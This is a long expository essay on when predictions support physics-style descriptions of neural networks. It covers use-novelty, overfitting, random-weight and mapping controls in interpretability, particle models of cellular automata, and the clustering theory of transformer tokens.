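A prediction can come after the observation. The philosopher John Worrall argued that a known result can support a theory as long as nobody used it to build the theory, a condition called *use-novelty*. Mercury's orbit is a standard example. By the 1880s astronomers knew that the point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun moves by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could account for. In 1915 Einstein derived this figure from general relativity. His equations had no constant he could have adjusted to get the right answer, so the match was strong evidence even though the observation was decades old.

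In 1982, Hopfield's simulations of his memory network showed that recall fails at roughly 0.15 stored patterns per unit. Three years later, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used spin-glass theory to calculate a threshold of about 0.14, without fitting any constant to the simulations.

Worrall argues that if a theorist uses a result to set a free parameter, the result supports that value of the parameter, assuming the theory is true, but doesn't support the theory itself. Suppose a theory of training includes a "temperature", and a researcher chooses the temperature that best reproduces a network's accuracy curve. The match is weak evidence for the theory, because the researcher would have chosen a different temperature to fit a different curve. But if the same temperature also gives the correct spread of the network's weights, that second match does support the theory.

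### Prediction as a guard against overfitting

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) offer a reason why it might matter whether someone proposes a hypothesis before or after examining the evidence. Some philosophers, including John Maynard Keynes, have thought this irrelevant. Hitchcock and Sober contrast prediction with *accommodation*, in which a scientist uses an observation to formulate the theory. Accommodation risks *overfitting*, or matching the random noise in the data as well as the underlying pattern.

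A model that fits the existing data exactly can predict new data much worse than one that fits less closely. Suppose a quantity equals x, and slightly noisy measurements at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 1.1, 1.9, 3.2, 3.8 and 5.1. A straight line fitted to these points misses each one slightly, while a fourth-degree polynomial passes through all five. At x = 6, where the true value is 6, the line gives 5.99 and the polynomial gives 11.1.

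Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a flawed method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting. A scientist who penalises every extra parameter may fit all the data and still arrive at a good theory. But readers of a paper often cannot tell how many versions of a theory its authors tried. A successful prediction reassures them because an overfitted theory would probably have predicted wrongly.

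Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, reach a similar but broader conclusion. In their view, prediction is instrumentally valuable because it gives scientists assurances they could in principle get in other ways but rarely can in practice. These assurances apply to inferences from data to phenomena, from phenomena to theories, and from theories to whole frameworks. Finding the same correlation in newly trained copies of a neural network would suggest that the phenomenon is real, but it would not show that a spin model explains the correlation, let alone that physics is the right framework for studying networks.

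### Prediction without explanation

In the second century, Ptolemy described each planet as moving around a small circle, an *epicycle*, whose centre travels around a larger circle. He set the sizes and speeds of the circles from observations, and his tables gave the positions of most planets years in advance, usually to within a few degrees. These predictions were use-novel, since Ptolemy could not have used future positions to set the circles. But planets do not move on epicycles around the Earth, and his model cannot be used to answer the sort of what-if question Woodward asks for, such as how Mars would move if the Sun were heavier.

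The model works partly because a planet's path as seen from Earth combines two nearly circular motions, the planet's and the Earth's. Circles are also very flexible. If rₖ, ωₖ and φₖ are the radius, speed and starting angle of circle k, a chain of circles traces the path

z(t) = Σₖ rₖ exp(i(ωₖt + φₖ))

With enough circles, this sum can approximate any smooth repeating path. Ptolemy used only a few, but an astronomer who could always add another circle would learn little from a good fit.

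Ptolemy's model of the Moon predicted its positions well but failed on its apparent size, which he had not fitted. The model brought the Moon almost twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others, so the Moon should sometimes have looked almost twice as wide. Predicting a different kind of quantity is therefore a more demanding test than predicting more values of the same kind.

Statisticians face the same issue. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticises the common assumption that a model with high explanatory power will also predict well. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

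error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance is the error from fitting the model's parameters to limited data. Researchers who want to explain try to minimise the bias, whereas those who want to predict try to minimise the combined error. A model with the wrong form can therefore predict better than one with the right form. For example, suppose an outcome equals 0.1x plus noise with a variance of 1, and a researcher has 25 observations in which x is either 1 or −1. The noise contributes 1 to the expected squared error of a new prediction. Estimating the coefficient adds 1/25, for a total of 1.04, while wrongly ignoring x adds only 0.1², for a total of 1.01.

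Conversely, a theory that describes causes still needs its predictions tested. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychologists' focus on causes has produced intricate theories of mechanism with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour.

### Explanation without a new prediction

A theory can also explain by unifying known results. The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. In his example, the kinetic theory of gases accounts for several laws that had seemed separate, including how a gas's pressure relates to its volume and how fast gases diffuse. Unifying these laws would be an achievement even if the theory predicted nothing new.

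Unification can be trivial, however. Softmax "energies" can describe any list of non-zero probabilities, including a weather forecast. To exclude trivial unification, Philip Kitcher, who developed Friedman's idea, required the shared pattern of derivation to be *stringent*, meaning that it restricts what people can derive with it.

Results that are already known can still test a theory if they weren't used to build it, a condition called use-novelty. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas from about a dozen phenomena, including Brownian motion and radioactivity. The estimates roughly agreed, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if molecules did not exist. A physics-style description of networks could gain similar support if researchers used one known regularity to set its constants, then derived several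 other known regularities without adjusting those constants.

### Control 1: derive the prediction without the physics

Researchers can use four controls to test whether a successful prediction supports a physics-style description in particular. The simplest is to replace every physics term in the derivation with its definition in terms of the network and see whether anything is missing.

This control is needed because evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. How much a result E supports a physics account P over a plain account Q depends on the ratio Pr(E | P) / Pr(E | Q). If both accounts imply E, the ratio is 1, and E does not favour the physics account.

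By this standard, two results don't count as evidence for physics-style descriptions. The effect of a language model's temperature setting follows from the softmax formula, and basic calculus gives a robustness bound at least as good as the one from Miñoza and colleagues.

The threshold for Hopfield's memory is a harder case. Without words such as "spin" and "energy", a theorist still has to average the logarithm of a sum over 2ᴺ states of the network. Physicists could do this because they had developed the *replica method*, which replaces the average of a logarithm with a calculation on many copies of the system. The calculation can be written in purely mathematical terms, so the physics vocabulary adds no premise. But without the work on spin glasses, theorists would have had no obvious way to find the threshold. Physics can therefore deserve credit for a method of calculation even when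 the network has no specifically physical property.

### Control 2: repeat the measurement with random weights

If a pattern also appears in a network with random weights, training cannot have produced it. The pattern may come from the network's architecture or the input text. Any claim about what a network has learned therefore needs a random-weights control.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference this control can make. The paper, first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, concerns sparse autoencoders rather than physics-style descriptions, but the same control applies to both.

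Heap and colleagues used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of each trained model and of three versions with random weights:

- the model's own weights from before training
- random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same kind of random numbers, except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits, which kept their trained values

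As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so its inputs carried no consistent information about the text.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and asked another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe each one from texts that activated it. Llama then used the description to judge which further examples had the correct tokens marked. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the random inputs stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

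The features of the trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. In the random networks, many features responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", so they were easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but in the random networks it did not.

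A random network can have interpretable features because its layers may preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and only a few entries of z are non-zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active along new directions. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks might also amplify this structure, but they do not know whether preserving or amplifying it matters more in transformers.

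They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. An autoencoder could also be accurately describing the simple computation in a random network. Their experiments cover one family of models, and earlier researchers found that similar scores did distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The evidence shows that a high average score does not establish that a feature is learned.

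A measuring tool such as a sparse autoencoder can need a random control too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model's trained weights but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or limited how far they could move from those values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One type could still learn a fair amount, because its feature directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. But a separate test, on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, also suggests that an autoencoder can score well without finding the right features. One popular design reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the data but closely matched only three of the features.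 Another design recovered nearly all 3,200.

The choice of random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights of the same size as the trained ones often resembled the trained model more closely than did networks with the model's actual starting weights, so both are worth trying. Some physics-style theories, including some results on how tokens cluster, are about untrained networks. Finding the predicted pattern with random weights is a success for those theories, though it gives no information about learning.

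### Control 3: limit the mapping

A physics-style description needs a mapping from the network to the physical system, such as a rule for which activations count as a spin. If researchers can choose any mapping, they can make almost any description fit. The philosopher John Searle raised this problem for computers. He argued that, on a loose enough definition of running a program, the molecules in a wall run a word processor, because some mapping will match their movements to the program's steps.

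*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for neural networks. The result concerns *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. An *alignment map*, an invertible function of the activations, determines which part to copy. Researchers train this map to make the predictions correct, then measure the percentage that are correct on held-out examples.

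According to the theorem, if the alignment map can be any invertible function, it can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for a task the network solves. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that every possible output is reachable from every layer. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can then treat each state as a label for its input and rearrange the labels to produce whatever outputs the algorithm requires.

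Flexible maps also worked in practice, even on networks that could not do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. On a small network with random weights, over 80 per cent of the predictions made with the most flexible maps were correct. In another task, the model had to complete a sentence about one named person giving something to another by supplying the recipient's name. On Pythia models with random weights, the flexible maps reached 100 per cent. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn this task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start of training.

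The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. Unlike flexible maps, linear maps fitted the 410-million-parameter model well only late in the model's training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out the case for linear maps. In earlier work on the paired-items task, Geiger and others could not match an algorithm to individual groups of units, but they could after a simple rotation of the activations. Researchers have since used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall in language models. Later parts of a network can also easily use linearly available information,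 because each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix.

This case supports linear maps as a starting point, but not as a rule. Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although they knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes concepts as often approximately linear but seldom perfectly so. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but admit they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests even linear maps can learn part of the task themselves.

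Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a more direct problem in *Parasite Features*. They invented a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". With a linear map, they could make a Pythia model respond to interventions as if it followed this rule. The map joined two unrelated directions in the activations, one that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes plural verbs more likely.

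They found the same problem in a more plausible case, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. A linear map appeared to locate this step in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 99.1 per cent of such problems correctly. When they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after deleting two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model does not rely on those dimensions to carry, although it may be able to compensate for the deletion. Simple rotations were less prone to the problem, though in theory they can still have it.

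The safest way to test a physics-style description is to fix the mapping before looking at the result. If that isn't possible, researchers can use the simplest mapping that works, test it on new inputs and fit the same kind of mapping to a random network for comparison. They can also delete the part of the activations that supposedly represents the physical quantity and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

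### Control 4: correct for the number of places searched

A large network offers many places to look for a physical pattern, and some will match by chance. The smallest GPT-2 model, whose attention heads researchers have described as spins, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. If a researcher computes some physical quantity for every head on 20 prompts and correlates it with the model's accuracy on those prompts, the best of the 144 correlations may look strong even if there is no real relationship.

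For normally distributed data, we can convert a correlation r between n pairs of values into

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

which follows Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom when there is no relationship. With n = 20, a single correlation has only a 0.52 per cent chance of exceeding 0.6 in either direction. If the heads are independent, the chance that all 144 stay below 0.6 is 0.9948¹⁴⁴, or about 47 per cent. The best one is therefore more likely than not to exceed 0.6. Repeating this calculation for every possible threshold gives an expected value of about 0.61 for the largest correlation, ignoring its sign.

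If a researcher reported only that head, the result would seem striking, because a single correlation of 0.61 has a p-value of about 0.004. But the best correlation would have to exceed about 0.72 to keep the risk of a false discovery across all 144 heads at 5 per cent. Trying ten physical quantities for each head would widen the search to 1,440 correlations, and the best would average about 0.71 by chance if they were all independent. Collecting more data helps considerably. With 200 prompts instead of 20, the best of 144 chance correlations would average only about 0.20.

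Heads in the same model are not independent, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. A *permutation test* doesn't assume independence. The researcher shuffles the accuracy scores among the prompts, recomputes all 144 correlations and records the largest. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the heads and accuracy but preserves the similarities between heads, so repeating this a thousand times shows how large the best correlation tends to be by chance. The researcher can also choose the best head on one set of prompts and measure its correlation on a new set. If the original correlation was due to chance, the new one should be close to zero on average.

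## Particles in cellular automata

A physical quantity can correlate with a system's behaviour without being enough to produce it. Researchers can test whether a particle-style description is sufficient by simulating only the particles and comparing the result with the original system. In *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) ran this test on systems much simpler than neural networks.

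### The density classification task

A one-dimensional *cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each in state 0 or 1. Here the row has 149 cells, and its ends join to form a ring. All the cells update together, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of the three cells on each side. These seven cells have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of states, so a table of 128 output bits defines the rule.

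In the *density classification task*, the ring starts in a random state. If more cells start at 1 than at 0, the rule must turn every cell to 1 within 298 steps, and otherwise it must turn every cell to 0. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das note in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* that the task is trivial for a two-layer neural network, because one output unit can add up all the cells. It is hard for a cellular automaton because no cell has access to the total. A rule that sets each cell to the majority state of its neighbourhood scored zero, because the ring freezes into blocks of 0s and 1s.

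There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, far too many to try, so Crutchfield and colleagues searched with a *genetic algorithm*. It scored 100 rules on 100 starting states, kept the best 20, and made 80 new ones by splicing pairs of these together and flipping a few bits at random. Each run repeated this for 100 generations. In 280 of 300 runs, the best rules worked by expanding a long block of one state until it filled the ring. Two typical rules of this kind gave the right answer about 65 per cent of the time on 149 cells, but only about half the time on 999.

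Nine runs produced rules that worked differently. Crutchfield and colleagues analysed two of these rules in detail, and the better one was right 77.5 per cent of the time on 149 cells and 72.8 per cent on 999. *The evolution of emergent computation* (Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1995) had already explained such rules in terms of particles.

### From cells to particles

Under this rule, the ring is disordered for a few steps and then settles into regions with simple patterns. Each region is all 0s (white), all 1s (black), or alternating 0s and 1s (checkerboard). Crutchfield and colleagues call these regions *domains*. A region counts as a domain only if its pattern is the same throughout and the rule preserves that pattern. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can scan the ring and mark each cell as part of a domain or a boundary.

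A boundary is a *particle* if it stays narrow and regularly returns to the same shape. If it shifts by d cells in the p steps before its shape repeats, its velocity is d/p. The rule has six kinds of boundary:

| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Velocity (cells per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | white | black | splits at once into γ and μ |
| β | black | white | 0 |
| γ | white | checkerboard | −1 |
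| μ | checkerboard | black | +1 |
| δ | checkerboard | white | −3 |
| η | black | checkerboard | +3 |

Particles with negative velocities move left. A table of collisions completes the description. In a collision, β and γ become η, μ and β become δ, and η and δ become β. The other two pairs annihilate, with η and μ leaving black and γ and δ leaving white. In every collision the domain between the two particles disappears, and whatever remains fits the domains on either side.

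Suppose the ring has settled into 60 black cells and 89 white ones. One of the two boundaries is an α, which splits into a γ moving left through the white region and a μ moving right through the black region, with checkerboard growing between them. The other boundary is a β, which stays still. The μ has only 60 cells to cross, so it reaches the β first, at step 60, and the two combine into a δ. The γ is then 120 cells to the left of the δ. The δ also moves left and closes the gap by two cells per step, so they meet at step 120 and annihilate, leaving the whole ring white, the right answer. The particles have compared the lengths of two regions far too long for any single cell's neighbourhood to cover.

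### Simulating only the particles

Hordijk and colleagues tested whether the particles were enough to account for the rules' scores. They defined the *condensation time* as the first step at which the ring consists entirely of domains and particles. From 10,000 random starting states, they measured how often each kind of particle was present at that time and how often each type of collision produced each result. Their model places particles around an empty ring according to these statistics, calculates which two will meet first, replaces them with the result of the collision, and repeats until no particles remain or time runs out, all without using the rule table.

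The model leaves out everything before the condensation time. Its particles have no width, only two can collide at once, and collisions are instantaneous. In some automata, the result of a collision depends on where each particle is in its cycle of shapes, but the model picks the result at random, with probabilities equal to the measured frequencies.

They tested five rules for density classification and five for a synchronisation task, in which the whole ring must end up alternating between all 0s and all 1s. The table gives the fraction of correct results, averaged over ten sets of 10,000 trials.

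| Rule | Density, automaton | Density, particles only | Synchronisation, automaton | Synchronisation, particles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 0.5145 | 0.5291 | 0.3161 | 0.3316 |
| 3 | 0.5487 | 0.5405 | 0.5063 | 0.4923 |
| 4 | 0.6923 | 0.7447 | 0.9991 | 0.9655 |
| 5 | 0.7702 | 0.7689 | 1.0000 | 0.9596 |

Hordijk and colleagues did not use the scores to build the model, so the predictions are use-novel. The first three density rules are a weak test, because guessing would also score 0.5. The fifth rule, which is almost identical to the one described above, is much better evidence, because the model's prediction was off by only 0.0013.

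The model's largest error was for the fourth density rule. Crutchfield and colleagues trace it to a temporary but sometimes long-lived domain that was missing from the list of domains. When this domain appeared, the measured condensation time was too late, so the model covered only the last stages, which the automaton usually gets right. For the best synchronisation rules, one cause of error was a domain whose pattern repeats every four cells. It cannot fill the automaton's ring of 149 cells, because 149 is not divisible by four, but it can fill the model's ring, so the model counts failures that never occur in the automaton.

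Hordijk and colleagues compared average scores, so the close match does not show that the model and the automaton fail on the same inputs. The model also cannot explain mistakes that arise before condensation. In one example from Crutchfield and colleagues, 48 per cent of the cells started at 1 (black), but by step 8 the black regions covered 65 cells and the white regions only 44. The particles then produced the answer "black", which was correct for step 8 but wrong for the original ring.

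### Predicting the effect of a change

The particle description can also be used to predict how changing a particle's velocity would change the outcome. One ancestor of the best rule, from generation 17, had a β that drifted to the right by one cell every three steps. If the other velocities stay the same, the example with 60 black and 89 white cells now ends with black filling the ring despite being in the minority, because the γ reaches the β after about 67 steps, while the μ would need 90. A rule from the next generation differs in only three of its 128 table entries, but its β stays still, and it scored 0.691 instead of 0.595. Crutchfield and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this change in velocity, which would be hard to spot by comparing the two tables.

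They also removed the checkerboard domain from several ancestors of the best rule by changing the table entries that keep it going. In the generation-17 rule, the score fell from 0.595 to 0.54, about ten times the typical variation between tests. In a generation-8 rule, which also produced checkerboards, the score stayed at 0.5. The checkerboards contributed to the score only in the later rule, so finding particles in a system does not show that they contribute to its performance.

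The particle description has also led to new theory. In *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) proved a limit on how many different results a collision between two given particles can have, and the automata they tested reached it. A researcher who has observed that many results for a collision therefore knows there are no others.

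### Gliders and real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a general criterion for when such patterns count as real. By this criterion, a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every item. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with a few dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, a short description of the bars plus about 90 bits to identify the wrong dots is enough.

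A shorter description can also reduce the computation needed for prediction. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton devised by John Conway. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. A *glider* is a pattern of five cells that reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell diagonally. To predict where a glider will be after 400 steps, we can move it 100 cells along its diagonal. Calculating every cell on a 200 × 200 grid for those steps would take 16 million updates. The shortcut is riskier because stray cells can destroy the glider, but Dennett thinks a large enough saving in computation can justify some errors.

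The density classifier's particles easily meet this criterion. Simulating the example with 60 black cells takes 120 steps, or 17,880 cell updates, but the particle description needs only one split and two collisions. Softmax "energies" do not meet it, because they do not shorten the calculation.

More than one description of the same data can meet Dennett's criterion. He imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series using different patterns, one simple but often wrong and the other complicated but more accurate. Both can make money, so both patterns are real. The criterion also sets no limit on how complicated the translation from data to pattern may be. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter version that requires a short program to be able to compute the interpretation. The machine that finds domains and particles seems to meet this requirement too, since it reads the cells in order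 and applies the same small set of transitions everywhere.

### When the rule is simpler than the particles

Crutchfield and colleagues argue that the rule table is too low-level to show how an automaton does the task. They compare studying the table to explaining how a calculator finds square roots by studying the electrons in its circuits. Marques-Pita and Rocha (2011), in *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*, disagree. They compress the table by removing inputs that make no difference. For a mirror-image version of a well-known rule called GKL, the compressed table fits in two sentences. A 0 becomes 1 only if the first and third cells to its right are both 1. A 1 becomes 0 only if the first and third cells to its left are both 0.

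The cellular automaton rules GKL and GP, the latter found by an evolutionary search, look entirely different at the particle level. GKL has three domains and six possible particles, while GP has at least ten domains, which allow at least 90 kinds of boundary. But the compressed tables show that GKL is a special case of GP, and the rules have similar scores of about 0.815 and 0.822.

This is good evidence that a particle description can exaggerate the difference between two systems. But the generation-17 and generation-18 rules show that rules with nearly identical tables can perform very differently. A compressed table is better than particles for comparing how cells update, but worse for predicting which colour will fill the ring. Particles may lose much of their advantage in prediction for a rule like GP, which has so many possible collisions.

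### What a neural network would need

The density classifier is an unusually favourable case for a particle description. Its cells have only two states, so a boundary is either present or absent. Six kinds of particle and five collisions cover most of what happens. A particle can keep the same velocity all the way around the ring because every cell follows the same rule at every step. Influence spreads by at most three cells per step, so distant particles cannot affect each other until they meet.

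Most transformers lack the discrete states, fixed update rule and local interactions of a cellular automaton. Their activations vary continuously, and each layer usually has its own weights, so a law that holds between layers 3 and 4 may fail between layers 20 and 21. An attention head can also move information directly between distant tokens. Researchers have used *computational mechanics*, the framework behind domains and particles, to look for belief states rather than particles in transformers.

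To match the result for cellular automata, researchers would need a fixed procedure for finding particles in a network's activations, and laws for how they move and interact from layer to layer. They could estimate the laws on one set of texts. Then, for new texts, they could find the particles at an early layer and simulate them to the final layer without running the layers in between. The simulation would have to reproduce the network's next-token probabilities for each text, not just its average accuracy, and use less computation than the network. It would also have to do better than a simple baseline, such as predicting the next token from the last token alone. If someone moved or deleted a particle in the network's activations, the output would have to change as the simulation predicted.

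## Tokens as interacting particles

In the most developed particle-style theory of transformers, the particles are the tokens, so nobody has to search for them in the activations. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) treat each token's vector as the position of a particle and each layer as a step in time. Attention acts as an attractive force because it moves each token towards a weighted average of the others. For a simplified transformer, they prove that the tokens almost always end up at a single point, which would erase the differences between them. In simulations, the tokens often stay in several separate clusters for a long time before they merge.

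### The equation of motion

Transformers regularly rescale their token vectors, typically by dividing each vector by its length and multiplying it by learned numbers. Geshkovski and colleagues ignore the learned numbers, which puts every token on a sphere of radius 1. The inner product xᵢ·xⱼ of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

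An attention head has three learned matrices. It multiplies the vectors by the *query* and *key* matrices, Q and K, before scoring them against each other, and by the *value* matrix, V, before averaging them. In the simplified model, all three are the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Token i then gives token j the weight

Aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

and moves according to

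dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − (xᵢ·xⱼ)xᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the part of xⱼ perpendicular to xᵢ, so token i moves along the sphere. β, an inverse temperature in physics terms, sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. Every token gets the same weight at β = 0, while at large β nearly all the weight goes to the token itself and its closest neighbours.

The time t replaces the layer number. If each layer changes a token's vector only slightly, a long series of layers resembles continuous motion. Real transformers have a limited number of layers and their updates can be large, but Geshkovski and colleagues state that the same techniques also give their results for discrete steps.

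The other simplifications remove more. The model has one attention head per layer and, unlike GPT-style models, lets tokens attend to later ones. It also has no *feed-forward layers*, the components that process each token separately. Geshkovski and colleagues call these layers critically important in practice but beyond the reach of their methods. They give some evidence for ignoring the learned scaling. In ALBERT XLarge, a language model that applies the same weights at every layer, the scaling numbers are all close to 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.008. They have no similar evidence for replacing Q, K and V with the identity. With this choice, nothing in the model depends on training, and its behaviour follows from β and the number, dimension and starting positions of the tokens.

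### Two tokens

Suppose there are only two tokens, with an angle θ between them. Each gives the other the weight 1/(1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))) and moves towards it at a speed equal to this weight times sin θ. Since both tokens move, the angle changes at the rate

dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ)))

The right-hand side is negative for every angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the tokens approach each other. If β = 0, the solution is tan(θ/2) = tan(θ₀/2)e⁻ᵗ, where θ₀ is the starting angle. Two tokens that start at 90 degrees are about 40 degrees apart after one unit of time, 15 degrees after two and 6 degrees after three. Tokens that start opposite each other do not move, because sin 180° = 0, but any slight change in the angle between them makes them approach each other.

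The two tokens approach each other much more slowly as β rises. The angle between them takes 2.4 units of time to shrink from 90 to 10 degrees at β = 0, 18 at β = 5 and about 465 at β = 9. A layer that adds its full attention output corresponds to roughly one unit, so at β = 9 the tokens would remain far apart in a transformer with a few dozen layers.

### The interaction energy

For n tokens, Geshkovski and colleagues define the *interaction energy*

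E = (1/2βn²) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

The energy is larger when tokens point in similar directions. With two tokens and β = 1, it is about 0.93 when they are perpendicular and 1.36 when they coincide. Under the equation of motion, the energy never falls, and it reaches its maximum when all the tokens are at the same point. The usual convention in physics has the opposite sign, so that systems move towards lower energy.

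An argument like Hopfield's applies here. The energy keeps rising but has an upper limit, so the tokens must approach an arrangement in which they stop moving. In three or more dimensions, every such arrangement except complete alignment is unstable, meaning that some small shift of the tokens would raise the energy further. Almost every starting position therefore leads to complete alignment.

As with Hopfield's network, the argument needs a condition on the weights. The equation of motion follows the slope of an energy of this form if the product QᵀK is symmetric and equal to V. The identity matrices satisfy this condition, but ordinary training does not enforce it. If V is instead minus the identity, the energy falls and the tokens spread out over the sphere. The theory therefore predicts what would happen if a specific part of the network, the value matrix, were changed.

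### Eventual collapse

The main theorem covers any number of tokens and any β ≥ 0, if the vectors have at least three dimensions. It comes from research on how coupled oscillators or moving agents synchronise. Geshkovski and colleagues learned of it only after releasing the first version of their paper, in which their own proof covered a narrower range of β. In two dimensions with β = 0, the equation of motion is the *Kuramoto model*, a standard model of coupled oscillators. The particle description was useful here because a theorem about synchronising systems already existed.

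A second theorem is more relevant to real networks because it allows any Q and K, as long as V is the identity. If all the tokens start in the same half of the sphere, they converge on one point exponentially fast. Random tokens almost certainly start this way if there are no more tokens than dimensions. With twice as many tokens as dimensions, the probability is one half. The theorem comes close to the demonstrations of irrelevance that Batterman and Rice ask of minimal models, because it shows that the details of Q and K do not affect whether such tokens converge. But it does not show how much the details of V matter.

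The theorem guarantees very little about speed. The proof allows a time scale as long as 2n·exp(2β), which is about 4.4 million units for 100 tokens and β = 5. The tokens usually move much faster than this, but the theorem describes what happens in the long run, so it does not show what a network will do in 12 or 48 layers.

### Long-lived clusters

If the tokens had time to reach the final state, a transformer could not represent different words differently. But in simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues found that tokens first gathered into two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9. These clusters were *metastable*, the physicists' term for a state that lasts a long time but not forever. The paper left a proof of this metastability as an open problem.

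Later work supplied one. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025), an overview by one of the theory's originators, describes the result for tokens that start in well-separated groups. Each group contracts to a tight cluster in a time proportional to β, and the clusters then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β. They stay apart this long because, as in the two-token example, the attraction between tight clusters is exponentially weak, so the energy hardly changes.

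At very large β, the two closest clusters merge while the others barely move, then the next two merge, and so on. A graph of the energy over time looks like a staircase, with a long flat stretch between mergers.

The theory also predicts roughly how many clusters will form. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) starts with tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere and replaces them with a smooth distribution, an approximation that suits very long prompts. It proves that small irregularities grow into a regular pattern of clusters, and derives the pattern's structure from β. According to Rigollet, this implies that the number of clusters grows roughly as √β, so quadrupling β should about double it.

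Rigollet also points out that the equation of motion matches *blurring mean-shift*, a statistical method Yizong Cheng described in 1995. The method groups data points by repeatedly moving each one towards the nearest peak in their smoothed density, recalculating the density as they move. On the sphere, with a bell-shaped smoothing function, the two are identical. A statistician could therefore predict temporary clusters, and estimate their number by counting peaks, without describing the tokens as particles.

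### Normalisation and long prompts

The theory is easier to use when every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ. Symmetry then keeps all the pairs equal, so one equation for ρ describes the whole system. Equal similarity is a reasonable approximation for random vectors in many dimensions, because they are nearly perpendicular. In simulations of the simplified model with 32 tokens, the equation predicted the onset of clustering more accurately in 1,024 dimensions than in eight.

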